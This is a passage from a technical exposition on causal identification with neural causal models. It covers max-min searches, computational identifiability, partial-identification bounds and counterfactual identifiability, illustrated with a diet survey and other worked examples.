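Xia and colleagues also argue that the neural search is easier than a symbolic method to adapt to new kinds of question and data, and this is their strongest reason for using it. To change the question, we change the quantity that the networks are trained to maximize and minimize. To add an experiment, we require the networks to fit its results too. A symbolic method for a new setting needs new rules and a proof that they are complete. *Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation* supports the argument by using the same search for counterfactual questions and for any mixture of observational and experimental data.

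Symbolic methods can already settle many of these cases. Shpitser and Pearl (2008), in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, characterised exactly which questions at each level can be answered with data from lower levels. Later work added complete methods for interventions that change a variable's mechanism without setting the variable to a constant. The neural search is most useful where no such theorem exists yet. When the smallest and largest answers it finds differ, they also show how far apart the possible answers are.

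### Identifiability relative to a search

If the ID algorithm classifies an effect as identifiable, unlimited data would determine it, but 100 rows may not be enough to estimate it well. The algorithm classifies an effect as non-identifiable if two SCMs compatible with the causal graph imply the same observational distribution but give different values for the effect, even if both SCMs are far-fetched. Bynum, Ranganath and Cho (2026), in *Computational Identifiability*, propose a notion of identifiability that depends on the sample size and on which SCMs are plausible.

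Their definition needs a prior, which is a probability distribution over SCMs, and a class of estimators, which are functions that turn a dataset into an answer. It also needs an error tolerance ε and a failure rate δ. An effect is computationally identifiable if some estimator in the class satisfies

P(|true effect − estimate| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

where the probability covers both the choice of SCM from the prior and the data that the SCM generates.

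To check whether an effect is identifiable, Bynum and colleagues draw many SCMs from a prior, generate a dataset from each, and calculate each true effect. They train a network to predict the effect from the dataset, then measure the share of new SCMs from the same prior for which the prediction is within ε of the true effect. They call this share the probability of identifiability. The network also predicts a range of plausible values, so it can estimate this probability for a new dataset whose true effect is unknown. In their tests, these estimates agreed with the measured shares for SCMs from the same prior.

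In the diet survey, the unknown is k, the number of low-vegetable eaters who would have high blood pressure after switching. Suppose the prior makes every k from 0 to 112 equally likely. The best single estimate for do(D=1) is the middle of the range, 110/256 or about 0.43. It is within 0.1 of the truth for about 45% of the models and within 0.22 for all of them. The max-min search finds only that the extremes are 0.44 apart, so the effect is not identifiable.

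Bynum and colleagues stress that their method tries to learn a shortcut from data to answer, rather than searching the space of SCMs for disagreement as the neural search does. The max-min search gives the most extreme model that fits the data as much weight as any other, while the new method weights models by a prior. If the prior contained no hidden confounding, a network could learn to answer 0.375 for the diet survey, where the true rate is 0.469, and would still pass every test on SCMs from that prior. The same problem arises when models agree only because their class is too small, but here the assumption is stated as a distribution that others can inspect.

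A prior can also supply information that a graph can't. In the instrument graph used in one of their tests, the effect is not identifiable if the mechanisms can be anything. But every SCM in the prior had linear mechanisms, so the effect equals the instrument's effect on the outcome divided by its effect on the treatment. The trained network learned to estimate the effect from simulated datasets of 10, 100 or 1,000 rows, and the probability of identifiability rose with the number of rows.

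Another test compares formulas that are all valid. In one graph, a researcher can estimate the effect by adjusting for nothing, for Z1, or for both Z1 and Z2. Theory shows that adjusting for nothing is better than adjusting for Z1 alone, but the choice between nothing and both depends on the mechanisms. With 1,000 rows per dataset and simple binary mechanisms, adjusting for both gave the smallest typical error, 0.0425 against 0.0444 for nothing. With random neural networks as mechanisms, adjusting for nothing was best, at 0.902 against 0.922. The differences are small, but the ID algorithm could not have found them because it treats all three options as equally good.

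Bynum and colleagues also mixed observational and experimental data in a case with hidden confounding, to estimate what would happen if everyone's treatment rose by one unit from its natural level. Replacing some of the observational rows with experimental ones helped, especially when the confounding was strong. But using only experimental rows was worse than using none, because the experiment assigned treatments from a different range, so its data alone didn't match the question.

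The last main test compared two effects, the average effect for people with a given characteristic and the effect for one particular person, which also depended on something unobserved. With 100 rows, the network could estimate the average effect from any mixture of data. It could estimate the individual effect only if the training data included counterfactual pairs, which show the same simulated person with and without the treatment. Real studies can rarely collect such pairs.

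Even with these pairs, the result depended on the network's design. One network, which averages all the rows together, explained 47% of the variation in individual effects. Another, which can compare individual rows and so match a person with their counterfactual twin, explained 89%. Increasing the dataset from 100 to 1,000 rows made the estimates of individual effects much worse, although more data can't make an effect less identifiable in the usual sense.

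When this kind of search fails, we learn only that one network, trained in one way, did not find an estimator. A success is more informative because the network's accuracy on new SCMs directly shows that an estimator exists for that prior. The max-min search gives no such assurance. If training fails to push its networks' estimates of the effect apart, we would conclude that the effect is identifiable when it may not be, and the fit to the data would not reveal the mistake.

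## What can be said when the data do not settle the answer?

Even when an effect is not identifiable, the graph and the data usually rule out some of its possible values. Partial identification means finding the range of values the effect takes across all SCMs that have the given graph and fit the data. For the original diet graph, we can find the range by counting.

### The simplest range

The rate under do(D=1) is (54 + k)/256, where the 54 already have high blood pressure on the high-vegetable diet and k is the number of low-vegetable eaters who would have it after switching. The survey allows any k from 0 to 112, so the rate is between 54/256 and 166/256. In general:

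P(D=1, B=1) ≤ P(B=1 | do(D=1)) ≤ P(D=1, B=1) + P(D=0)

The economist Charles Manski published bounds of this kind in 1990, and *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (Bellot and Dhir, 2026) uses them to check a newer method. The minimising and maximising NCMs from an earlier section reach the two ends of the range, 0.211 and 0.648, so no method can narrow it without more information.

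By the same argument, the rate under do(D=0) lies between 78/256 and 222/256. The effect of the high-vegetable diet is the difference between the two rates, so it can be anything from −168/256 to 88/256. The lower end is minus the share of people who either eat the high-vegetable diet and have normal blood pressure (90) or eat the low-vegetable diet and have high blood pressure (78). The upper end is the share of everyone else (54 + 34). Neither share can be negative, so the range always includes zero. With this graph, we can never tell from a survey of two binary variables whether a treatment helps or harms on average.

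### Narrowing the range

Suppose a doctor is sure that eating vegetables never raises anyone's blood pressure. Then the 34 low-vegetable eaters with normal blood pressure would still have normal blood pressure if they switched to eating more vegetables, so at most 78 of the 112 low-vegetable eaters would have high blood pressure after switching. This lowers the upper end of the range from 166/256 to 132/256, or 0.516.

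Suppose the doctor also believes that people who avoid vegetables are in no better health than those who eat them. If they switched to the high-vegetable diet, their rate of high blood pressure would then be at least 54/144, the rate among people who already eat it, so at least 42 of them would have it. Together, the two assumptions give a range from 96/256 to 132/256, or 0.375 to 0.516.

The true rate, 0.469, is inside this range, but the first assumption is false in the diet model, where 72 people have high blood pressure only on the high-vegetable diet. The range contains the true rate because 66 of the 112 would have high blood pressure after switching, which happens to be below 78. If 90 of them would have had it, the true rate would have been outside the range, and the survey data would have been the same.

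An experiment can narrow the range without such assumptions. Suppose a researcher tosses a coin for each person and gives the winners free vegetables, and this gift affects blood pressure only through diet. Per 256 winners, half of the 112 low-vegetable eaters switch, and 33 of these 56 then have high blood pressure. The coin toss makes the winners and losers alike, so the rate under do(D=1) is the same in both groups. Among the winners, the response is unknown only for the 56 people who still refuse vegetables. The rate is therefore between (54 + 33)/256 and (54 + 33 + 56)/256, or 0.340 and 0.559. The width of this range is the share of people who refuse, so the range would shrink to a point if nobody refused.

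### Finding ranges for other graphs

Counting by hand soon becomes impractical. Zhang and colleagues show that unobserved variables with finitely many values are enough, and use this result to turn the problem into an optimisation that a computer can solve. For the diet graph there are eight unknown probabilities, one for each combination of R_D and R_B. The survey fixes four sums of these probabilities, and the rate under do(D=1) is another sum. Finding the smallest and largest rates consistent with the survey is a linear programme, which computers solve quickly.

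Graphs with several independent hidden influences are harder because their probabilities are multiplied together. In the earlier example with three binary variables, where Z affects X and X affects Y, suppose that Z and Y share one hidden influence and X and Y share another. Each influence needs up to 32 values, so every probability in the survey is a sum of products over 32 × 32 = 1,024 pairs. Zhang and colleagues prove that the smallest and largest values of this polynomial problem are exactly the ends of the range, but solving it can take exponentially long.

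They therefore also offer an approximate method for finite data. It starts from a prior over the probabilities and the mechanisms. It then alternates between drawing a hidden value for each person in the data and redrawing the probabilities and mechanisms based on those values. Each round gives one value of the effect. After thousands of rounds, the smallest and largest values approximate the range.

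With 10,000 rows from a front-door graph, where the effect is identifiable, the draws clustered around the true value, 0.5085. Another test used records from the International Stroke Trial, a large randomised trial, filtered to create hidden confounding. The outcome was a patient's health after six months on a scale from 0 to 3, and the true average for aspirin alone was 1.34. Manski's bounds gave a range from 0.31 to 2.87. The new method gave a narrower range, 0.44 to 2.32, which still covers more than 60% of the scale.

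### Neural searches for the two ends

The max-min training in the previous section already searches for the two ends of the range of possible answers. Here we report those ends instead of checking whether they coincide.

*A Generative Adversarial Framework for Bounding Confounded Causal Effects* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) proposes a neural search for bounds on causal effects when variables are continuous. Such variables have no finite list of response functions to optimise over, so the method uses a network's weights in place of the list. One network computes a variable from its parents, and a second network, the generator, turns random noise into the weights of the first. Each draw of noise produces one response function, such as one person's blood pressure at every possible diet. Training the generator changes how common each kind of response is. The generator is trained to imitate the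 real data, as in a GAN, while an extra term in the loss pushes the effect up or down.

Balazadeh, Syrgkanis and Krishnan (2022), in *Partial Identification of Treatment Effects with Implicit Generative Models*, found this kind of training unstable. They measure the mismatch between simulated and real data directly, with the Sinkhorn divergence, a quickly computed approximation to the Wasserstein distance. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into another. Their method first trains the networks only to fit the data and takes the remaining mismatch as the tolerance. It then pushes the effect up or down while trying to keep the mismatch within that tolerance.

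### Why continuous variables are harder

Suppose the survey recorded grams of vegetables per day, and we want the effect of moving everyone from 100 grams to 400 grams. This effect depends only on people's response curves at those two amounts. Hardly anyone eats exactly 400 grams, so we can add a spike of any height to the curves at 400, and the model will still generate data that look like the survey. The range of effects consistent with the survey is therefore infinitely wide.

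Balazadeh and colleagues saw such spikes when they trained flexible networks to maximise the effect directly, even in a graph where the effect is identifiable. The change in a curve between two points is its average slope times the distance between them, so they instead maximise the average slope and give some weight to slopes outside the interval. A spike at 400 grams rises inside the interval and falls just outside it, so it no longer increases this weighted average much. However, the quantity they maximise is no longer exactly the effect, and the approximation gets worse as they put more weight outside the interval.

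They proved that the ends of their ranges converge to the correct values when the true SCM is linear and is itself a graph-constrained NCM. In simulations with 5,000 rows, their ranges were narrower and more stable than those from Hu and colleagues' method, which sometimes did not contain the true effect.

### A consistency theorem for continuous and categorical variables

Tan, Blanchet and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Partial Identification Using Neural Causal Models with Continuous Treatment*, a paper also published as *Consistency of Neural Causal Partial Identification*, went beyond linear models. Their main assumptions are:

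- All observed and unobserved variables stay within fixed limits.
- The mechanism of each continuous variable is Lipschitz with constant L, which means that if its inputs move by some distance, its output moves by at most L times that distance. For a categorical variable, the same holds for the probability of each category, and private random noise then picks the category.
- The unobserved variables are independent. The possible values of each one form a finite number of separate pieces, and each piece is a smoothly stretched or bent cube of some dimension. A single point counts as a cube of dimension zero.

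The Lipschitz assumption excludes the spikes. If L is 0.1 units of blood pressure per gram, a curve can be at most 1 unit higher at 400 grams than at 390 grams, where the survey may include some people.

Tan and colleagues first show that NCMs can approximate every SCM of this kind. For any intervention, the Wasserstein distance between the SCM's and the NCM's outcome distributions is at most a constant times the sum of the error in the mechanisms and the error in the noise distribution. The constant depends only on the graph, L and the limits on the variables. Separate networks can therefore approximate the mechanisms and the noise distribution.

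The networks for the mechanisms have a standard design, and their error shrinks as they get deeper. The networks for the noise have three stages. The first maps a uniform random number to a point on a curve that winds through a whole cube, with more of its length where the noise is more probable. The second bends the cube into the shape of one piece. The third picks one of the pieces at random, with the right probabilities. All three stages have useful gradients for training, unlike the step-function networks in the proof for finite variables.

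If the noise has dimension d and the network has N weights, the error is of order N^(−1/d) for a wide network and N^(−2/d) for a deep one, provided that the noise is not too improbable anywhere within its pieces. With d = 4, halving the error takes 16 times as many weights in a wide network and 4 times as many in a deep one. The match here is approximate and covers only interventions, whereas for finite variables it was exact at all three levels.

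### Where the estimated ends converge

The estimator for the lower end searches among NCMs whose simulated data are within a tolerance of the real data in Sinkhorn distance, looking for the one with the smallest effect. As the sample grows, the networks grow and the tolerance shrinks. The mechanism networks must have a Lipschitz constant of at most √(d_in × d_out) × L, where d_in and d_out are the largest numbers of inputs and outputs of any mechanism. The square-root factor gives the networks enough freedom to approximate the true mechanisms. With four inputs and one output, for example, the networks may be up to twice as steep as the true mechanisms.

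Tan and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the estimate eventually stays between two values:

- the smallest effect in any SCM that fits the data under the looser Lipschitz limit
- the true effect

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the estimate converges to one number. But the estimate depends only on the data, so the same guarantee must hold if the true model is any other SCM that meets the assumptions and gives the same data, including SCMs with much smaller effects. The estimate therefore can't stay far above the correct lower end, though it can end up too low because of the looser limit. The same argument, with the signs reversed, applies to the upper end. If the effect is identifiable, both estimates converge to it.

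The researcher has to supply L, and the range gets wider as L increases. Data can't fully justify the choice, because L also limits how people would respond to amounts they never eat.

### What goes wrong without a Lipschitz limit

Tan and colleagues also give an example in which the search fails even though the effect is identifiable and there is no hidden confounding. A recorded variable X affects both a treatment T and an outcome Y. In the true model, X is −1 for half the people and 0 for the other half:

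- Where X = −1, half the people get the treatment, and it raises the average outcome from 0 to 1.
- Where X = 0, 5/8 of people get the treatment. The average outcome is 3/5 with it and 1/3 without it.

The true average effect is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (3/5 − 1/3) = 19/30, or about 0.633.

The rival model splits the people at X = 0 into two equal groups, one at 0 and one at a tiny number δ. In the group at 0, half get the treatment and the average outcome is 0 with or without it. In the group at δ, 3/4 get the treatment and the average outcome is 1 with or without it. Together, 5/8 of the people in the two groups get the treatment, with an average outcome of 3/5 among the treated and 1/3 among the others, exactly as in the true model. But in the rival model the treatment has no effect on any of these people, so the average effect over the whole population is only 1/2.

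In effect, the rival model has a confounder in the decimal places of X. The Wasserstein distance between the two models' data is at most δ/2, so for any tolerance above zero, a rival with small enough δ matches the data within that tolerance. The lower end of the estimated range therefore stays at 0.5 or below, however large the sample. The rival's outcome rises from 0 to 1 as X moves from 0 to δ, so its Lipschitz constant must be at least 1/δ. Any fixed limit on the Lipschitz constant excludes the rival once δ is small enough.

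### Tests of the method

Tan and colleagues compared their method with Autobounds, a program that builds and solves polynomial problems like those of Zhang and colleagues. Both tests used an instrument graph and 5,000 rows. In the first, all variables were binary. In the second, the instrument and the outcome were continuous, so the researchers had to round each to eight values before running Autobounds. The resulting problem still had about 16,000 unknowns.

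| Variables | Method | Average range | Best possible range | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Neural | −0.49 to 0.05 | −0.45 to −0.04 | −0.31 |
| Binary | Autobounds | −0.45 to −0.05 | −0.45 to −0.04 | −0.31 |
| Continuous | Neural | 2.49 to 3.24 | Unknown | 3 |
| Continuous | Autobounds | 1.40 to 3.48 | Unknown | 3 |

In the binary test, the neural range is wrong by less than 0.1 at each end, but the error matters because it makes the range include zero. The neural range therefore doesn't show that the treatment lowers the outcome, as the best possible range does. In the continuous test, the neural range is much narrower, and it contained the true effect in all 50 runs. The best possible range isn't known for this test, so we can't tell whether the neural range is as wide as it should be. The researchers chose the networks' Lipschitz limit of 8 for each layer.

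They also trained networks on data from the true model of the counterexample. With ordinary networks of 128 units per layer, the limit made little difference. With tiny networks of three units, it made the range narrower but slightly biased. A standard statistical estimator did better than either version, as we might expect for an identifiable effect.

### More accurate ends for finite variables

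As in max-min training, the penalty weight λ must be small for the networks to fit the data, but training becomes unreliable when λ is very small. In *Estimating Causal Bounds from Observational Data With Neural Generative Models*, Zhu, Amruth and colleagues (2026) therefore train several networks at moderate values of λ and extrapolate the estimated bound to λ = 0. They prove that, under smoothness conditions, the estimated bound changes linearly with λ when λ is small.

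The previous section's formula for a diet graph without a dashed arrow shows the idea, although it uses a different measure of fit. The maximising network's answer is 0.3965 at λ = 0.02 and 0.3859 at λ = 0.01. A line through these points gives 0.3753 at λ = 0, close to the correct 0.375.

In one of Zhu and colleagues' tests, the true range was −0.427 to 0.361. Their extrapolation gave −0.430 to 0.363, while the trained networks without extrapolation gave about −0.450 to 0.388. They also compared four methods on simulated data with known ranges. These are the average errors, taking both ends together:

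| Graph | Autobounds | Hu and colleagues | Tan and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument, two values | 0 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Instrument, three values | 0 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Instrument with a proxy variable | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Instrument with a mediator | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

For the simple instrument graphs, Autobounds is exact and there is no reason to train a network. On the other two graphs, it didn't finish and its ranges were too wide. Those ranges still contain the true value, whereas a neural range can also be too narrow and miss it.

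The two older neural methods became less accurate as Zhu and colleagues widened the networks. Larger networks can represent more SCMs, and the consistency theorem requires networks that grow with the data, but the theorem also assumes that training finds the best weights. Zhu and colleagues' own method works only for variables with finitely many values.

### Ranges from a limited sample

A range can be wide because the survey is small or because the causal question has no single answer even with unlimited data. Bellot and Dhir's results show the relative size of these two effects for two binary variables when the researcher doesn't know the graph. They averaged the widths of the ranges over all interventional and counterfactual questions. With the sampling method of Zhang and colleagues, the average width fell from 0.92 with 10 rows to 0.71 with 100 and 0.63 with 400. Bellot and Dhir's own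 network, pretrained on simulated SCMs, started at 0.70 with 10 rows and also reached 0.63 with 400, so most of the width remained with either method.

A 95% interval can exclude values that fit the data perfectly. The earlier prior makes every k from 0 to 112 equally likely, and even an enormous survey leaves it unchanged because the survey contains no information about k. The middle 95% of the probability therefore runs from about 3 to 109, which excludes 0 and 112. Bellot and Dhir state a theorem that, in large samples, intervals of this kind cover the whole range of values that fit the data with the stated probability. This can be true of an interval constructed to contain that range, but not of one that contains 95% of the probability for the effect. Their result for 100% intervals doesn't have this problem, and Zhang and colleagues also use 100% intervals.

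### When a range is too wide to act on

Whether a range is narrow enough depends on the decision. Balazadeh and colleagues give the example of a cancer doctor who may only need to know that a drug reduces the risk, not by how much. For that doctor, a range entirely on one side of zero is enough.

Suppose a government is considering a programme that would move everyone to the high-vegetable diet, and wants to know whether it would lower the rate of high blood pressure, currently 132/256. From the survey alone, the rate under the programme could be anywhere from 54/256 to 166/256, so the programme could help or harm. The experiment with free vegetables narrows the range to between 87/256 and 143/256, which still includes the current rate. If the people who accept the vegetables respond like the rest of the low-vegetable eaters, about three quarters of the 112 low-vegetable eaters would have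 to accept before the whole range fell below 132/256. A more attractive offer might persuade enough of them, but a larger survey would not narrow the range.

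## Can a neural causal model answer counterfactual questions?

A trial that assigned everyone's diet at random would show how the high-vegetable diet affects blood pressure in the whole population, but not what the diet would have done for a particular person, because we observe each person on only one of the two diets.

### Two models that no experiment can separate

Suppose X is 1 if a patient gets a treatment and Y is 1 if the patient recovers. X and an unobserved variable U are independent fair coin tosses, each 0 or 1. Two models to compare are Y ← U and Y ← X xor U.

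In both models, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated ones recover, whether patients choose their own treatment or a researcher assigns it. The models match at levels 1 and 2, so no survey or trial of any size can distinguish them. But under Y ← U the treatment has no effect on any patient, while under Y ← X xor U it cures half of them and stops the other half from recovering. For an untreated patient who did not recover, the probability that the treatment would have worked is therefore 0 under Y ← U and 1 under Y ← X xor U.

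The diet example is less extreme. Suppose a researcher has the survey and also a perfect trial, which shows that 120 of 256 people would have high blood pressure on the high-vegetable diet. Of those 120, 54 already eat that diet, so the other 66 are low-vegetable eaters who would have high blood pressure after switching. The counterfactual question is what fraction of the 78 low-vegetable eaters who now have high blood pressure are among these 66. Only 34 low-vegetable eaters have normal blood pressure, so at least 32 of the 66 must come from the 78, and all 66 could. The answer is therefore between 32/78 and 66/78, or 0.41 and 0.85. The true value is 48/78. A larger trial would not narrow the range.

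The same two datasets are enough to answer some other counterfactual questions. If everyone ate the low-vegetable diet, 168 people would have high blood pressure, 78 of whom already eat it. The remaining 90 are among the 144 high-vegetable eaters, so the rate in that group would be 90/144 = 0.625 instead of 0.375.

### What a graph implies about counterfactuals

In *Neural Causal Models for Counterfactual Identification and Estimation*, Xia, Pan and Bareinboim use a casino to show that a causal graph restricts counterfactuals as well as interventions. The casino has three slot machines, numbered 0, 1 and 2. Every day one of them pays out 20% of the time, one 40% and one 60%. A data scientist supposes that the casino predicts each customer's choice from their mood, then sets the predicted machine to 40%, the next machine to 60% (0 follows 2) and the remaining one to 20%.

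If the machines are equally popular, customers in this model win 40% of the time on every machine, and they would win at the same rate if somebody assigned the machines. Nothing at level 1 or 2 suggests hidden confounding. But customers who chose machine 2 would have won 60% of the time on machine 0. If the true graph has only an arrow from the choice to winning, a customer's choice carries no information about the machines, so the win rate on machine 0 must be 40% whichever machine the customer chose. The data scientist's model therefore satisfies every level 2 constraint of this graph but violates a level 3 constraint.

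A graph-constrained NCM can't make this mistake, because its networks for the choice and for winning share no random number. Xia, Pan and Bareinboim prove that such NCMs satisfy all the level 3 constraints of their graph. These NCMs can also match any SCM with that graph at level 3, as an earlier section described.

### Extending the search to counterfactuals

By the same reasoning as for interventions, these two properties imply that we can consider only NCMs, rather than all SCMs, when determining whether a counterfactual quantity is identifiable from a graph and a collection of datasets.

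The max-min search therefore works as before, except that both networks must fit every dataset at once, and one maximizes a counterfactual quantity while the other minimizes it. With the diet survey and the perfect trial, the two networks should end at 32/78 and 66/78. Under the same assumptions as for interventions, Xia, Pan and Bareinboim prove that the search is sound and complete for any graph, any counterfactual question, and any mix of observational and experimental data.

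We can compute a counterfactual from an NCM by repeating the calculation of 48/78 with random draws of the noise in place of people. About 3,050 of 10,000 draws would give a low-vegetable eater with high blood pressure. We would set D to 1 for each of these draws and count how many still give high blood pressure.

The 2021 paper's method calculates the probability of each row, so it is called likelihood training. It is practical only for small problems, and a single variable made of 16 binary digits already has 65,536 values. Xia, Pan and Bareinboim therefore train the NCM as a GAN. The mechanisms together generate rows, and a second network, the critic, compares them with real ones. To fit data from a trial of X, they replace the mechanism for X with the assigned value, and the critic compares the resulting rows with the trial's.

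### How well the search worked

Xia, Pan and Bareinboim tested the search on four questions about a treatment X and an outcome Y:

- The average treatment effect, which is a level 2 question.
- The effect of treatment on the treated, which compares the two treatments among people who chose X=1. For the high-vegetable diet it is 0.375 − 0.625, a fall of 25 percentage points.
- The natural direct effect, which is the part of the effect that bypasses an intermediate variable W. Each person's W stays at the value it would have had without the treatment.
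- The counterfactual direct effect, which is the same comparison among people who chose X=1. Researchers use it to study discrimination, with X as a characteristic such as race.

They asked each question for four graphs, once with observational data alone and once with data from a trial of X added, for a total of 32 settings. For each setting they did 20 runs, each with a new random SCM and 10,000 rows. They trained four pairs of networks per run and called a quantity identifiable if the gap was below 0.05.

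The GAN version gave more correct verdicts on average than the likelihood version. The likelihood version was slightly better when the quantity was identifiable but much worse when it wasn't, because its two networks often converged on similar answers. Wrongly calling a quantity identifiable is the more dangerous error, since a researcher who trusts the verdict will report an estimate that is probably wrong. When one variable had 16 binary digits, the likelihood version failed, while the GAN version still gave reasonable verdicts, though it leaned towards "not identifiable".

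The likelihood version did well on the eight graphs of the 2021 paper, but on a ninth graph the bias also affects ordinary level 2 effects. In this graph, a recorded variable Z affects both X and Y, and shares one hidden cause with X and another with Y. The average effect of X on Y is not identifiable, but the likelihood version's gap still closed during training, while the GAN version's gap stayed wide. Xia, Pan and Bareinboim have no theoretical explanation. They suspect that the likelihood version tends to attribute associations to one-way arrows rather than to shared noise, and so treats the graph as if it had no hidden causes.

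For the identifiable quantities, they also trained single networks on 1,000 to 100,000 rows, without pushing the estimates up or down. With the larger samples, the GAN version's average error was consistently below 0.05, even with 16 digits. All of these tests used simulated data and small graphs, and the networks were given the correct graph.

### Abduction, action and prediction

Doctors, judges and engineers often want an answer about one individual. Pearl's general procedure for this has three steps, and the diet calculation of 48/78 already followed it:

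1. Abduction: use the known facts to update the distribution of the noise.
2. Action: replace the mechanism of the variable we want to change.
3. Prediction: run the changed model on the updated noise.

In the diet model, abduction leaves us uncertain because a yes-or-no outcome can't distinguish the 48 people who would still have high blood pressure from the 30 who would not. A continuous outcome contains more information, and researchers often assume that it contains enough to recover the noise exactly. *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models* (Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah, 2023) studies mechanisms that make this possible. A mechanism is bijective, or invertible, if, when the parents' values are fixed, each value of the noise gives a different outcome and every possible outcome comes from some value of the noise. Abduction then gives a single value of the noise for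 each person, and prediction gives a single outcome.

Many common models are invertible, including additive and location-scale models. In an additive model, the outcome is a function of the parents plus noise. A location-scale model also multiplies the noise by a positive number that depends on the parents.

### Invertibility alone is too weak

Suppose that untreated outcomes follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and treated outcomes follow one with mean 2 and variance 4. There is no hidden confounding. Let U and W be independent standard normal noise. All three of these models fit the data and every possible trial:

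| Untreated outcome | Treated outcome | Treated outcome of a person who is at 1 untreated | People whose outcome the treatment raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | 2 + 2U | 4 | 98% |
| U | 2 − 2U | 0 | 75% |
| U | 2 + U + √3 W | 3 on average, usually between −0.4 and 6.4 | 88% |

The average effect is 2 in every row. The model with 2 + 2U keeps everyone's rank. A person whose untreated outcome is 1 would have a treated outcome of 4, and both are at the 84th percentile of their distributions. The model with 2 − 2U is also invertible but reverses the ranks, so the same person moves to the 16th percentile. The model with W isn't invertible, because W can't be inferred from an untreated outcome.

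Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove that two invertible mechanisms give the same counterfactuals exactly when some relabelling of the noise, the same for all values of the parents, turns one into the other. In the rank-keeping model, replacing U with −U in both formulas changes no counterfactual, but replacing it only in the treated formula gives the rank-reversing model.

A fitted location-scale model always gives 4, because its positive multiplier rules out reversed ranks. This assumption, which is built into the model, determines the answer.

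### Conditions that make the answer unique

Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove that an invertible mechanism's counterfactuals are identifiable from observational data in three situations.

If there is no hidden confounding, a neural causal model can answer counterfactual questions about a single-number outcome if that outcome always rises with the noise, or always falls with it, for every value of the parents. The counterfactual outcome is then the value with the same rank in the other group, which is 4 in the example.

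With hidden confounding, a researcher can use an instrument, a variable that is independent of the noise and affects the outcome only through the treatment. The outcome must again rise or fall steadily with the noise, and the functions must be smooth. At every value of the noise, some people must get each treatment. The instrument must also have at least as many values as the treatment and influence it strongly. If both have two values, a strong influence means that the instrument changes the probability of treatment by at least some fixed amount at every value of the noise. The offer of free vegetables would fail these conditions if some people never ate the high-vegetable diet, with or without the offer.

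Finally, a recorded variable Z may account for all the dependence between the treatment and the noise. The outcome can then consist of several numbers and need not steadily rise or fall as the noise increases, but Z must shift the distribution of the noise enough. The theorem is for continuous treatments, but we can see why it works with the two treatments above. Let Z be age, and suppose that U has mean 1 instead of 0 in one age group. The treated patients in this group will have a mean outcome of 4 if the mechanism is 2 + 2U and 0 if it is 2 − 2U, so the data can rule out one of the mechanisms.

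This argument requires age to affect the outcome only through U. If the treatment can also work differently at different ages, the mechanism for this group could be 6 − 2U. The treated patients would then have mean 4 and variance 4, the same as under 2 + 2U. But a patient whose untreated outcome is 2 would have a treated outcome of 6 under 2 + 2U and 2 under 6 − 2U. The researcher therefore has to justify leaving out an arrow from age to the outcome, which is hard for most recorded characteristics.

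### Two tests with known answers

Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues first tested their method on ellipses. The noise consists of the lengths of an ellipse's two axes, the treatment is an angle, and the outcome is the point on the ellipse at that angle. Given one point and its angle, the model has to predict the rest of the ellipse. A third variable affects both the angles and the axes, and the model can use it as Z. The average error was 1%, compared with about 6,600% for two ordinary generative models that ignored the causal structure.

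The second test was about video streaming. A video player chooses the quality of each few seconds of video, and the speed of the download depends on this choice and on the unseen capacity of the network. Engineers want to replay old sessions to see how a new way of choosing would have done. Here there is a good reason to expect a steady rise, since more capacity gives a faster download at any quality. A simulator supplied the true answers. The errors below are percentages of the error of a standard simulation that assumes the choice of quality doesn't affect download speed:

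| Data | Error | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Quality chosen at random | 4.1% | 28 seconds |
| Trial of ten selection methods, used as an instrument | 10.0% | 127 seconds |
| The same trial, with the earlier method CausalSim | 9.3% | 1,091 seconds |
| Choices based only on recorded buffer level, used as Z | 10.4% | 37 seconds |
| Trial of two buffer-based methods | 6.4% | 49 seconds |

The differences between some rows are small compared with the variation between runs. For example, the 10.4% has a standard deviation of 7.8 points.

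### Outcomes with many dimensions

Ranks can order single numbers, but pairs of numbers have no obvious order, let alone X-rays with 192 × 192 = 36,864 pixels. Suppose the noise consists of two independent standard normal numbers, so that rotating it doesn't change its distribution. A model could rotate the noise only for treated people and still fit all the data, but it would give each of them a different counterfactual than a model without the rotation. In the ellipse test with no confounding, the 2023 method could not rule this out, and its error was 607%.

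De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025), in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, replace rank with a condition from optimal transport, the study of the cheapest way to move one distribution onto another. For each value of the parents, the mechanism T must turn the noise into outcomes while moving points the smallest possible average squared distance. Yann Brenier proved in 1991 that, under fairly general conditions, exactly one such map exists. It satisfies

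(T(u₁) − T(u₂)) · (u₁ − u₂) ≥ 0

for any two noise points u₁ and u₂, where the dot multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. In one dimension this means that more noise never gives a lower outcome. Rotating the cloud by 180 degrees breaks the inequality. Rotating it by 30 degrees does not, but leaving every point in place is cheaper, so the transport condition rules out both.

In the dynamic version, a network learns the velocity at which points flow from the noise to the data. Running the flow backwards from a person's outcome is the abduction step, and running it forwards with different parents is the prediction step. The main theorem assumes no hidden confounding, noise with as many dimensions as the outcome, and densities that stay between positive limits on bounded convex regions. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues extend the result to instruments and to front-door graphs like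 the sodium one.

The theorem fixes the noise as uniform on a cube. In several dimensions this choice can change the counterfactual answer, although De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues treat it as essentially arbitrary. In one dimension it is arbitrary, because a person's rank doesn't depend on it. Suppose an outcome consists of two jointly normal measurements with mean 0. Untreated, they are independent with variances 4 and 1. Treated, both have variance 5 and their covariance is 4. Take a person whose untreated outcome is (2, 0). If the noise is standard normal, the transport condition gives this person a treated outcome of (2, 1). If the noise has the same distribution as the untreated outcomes, it gives about (2.14, 1.32). Both models fit all the data, and we can't observe the noise to choose between them.

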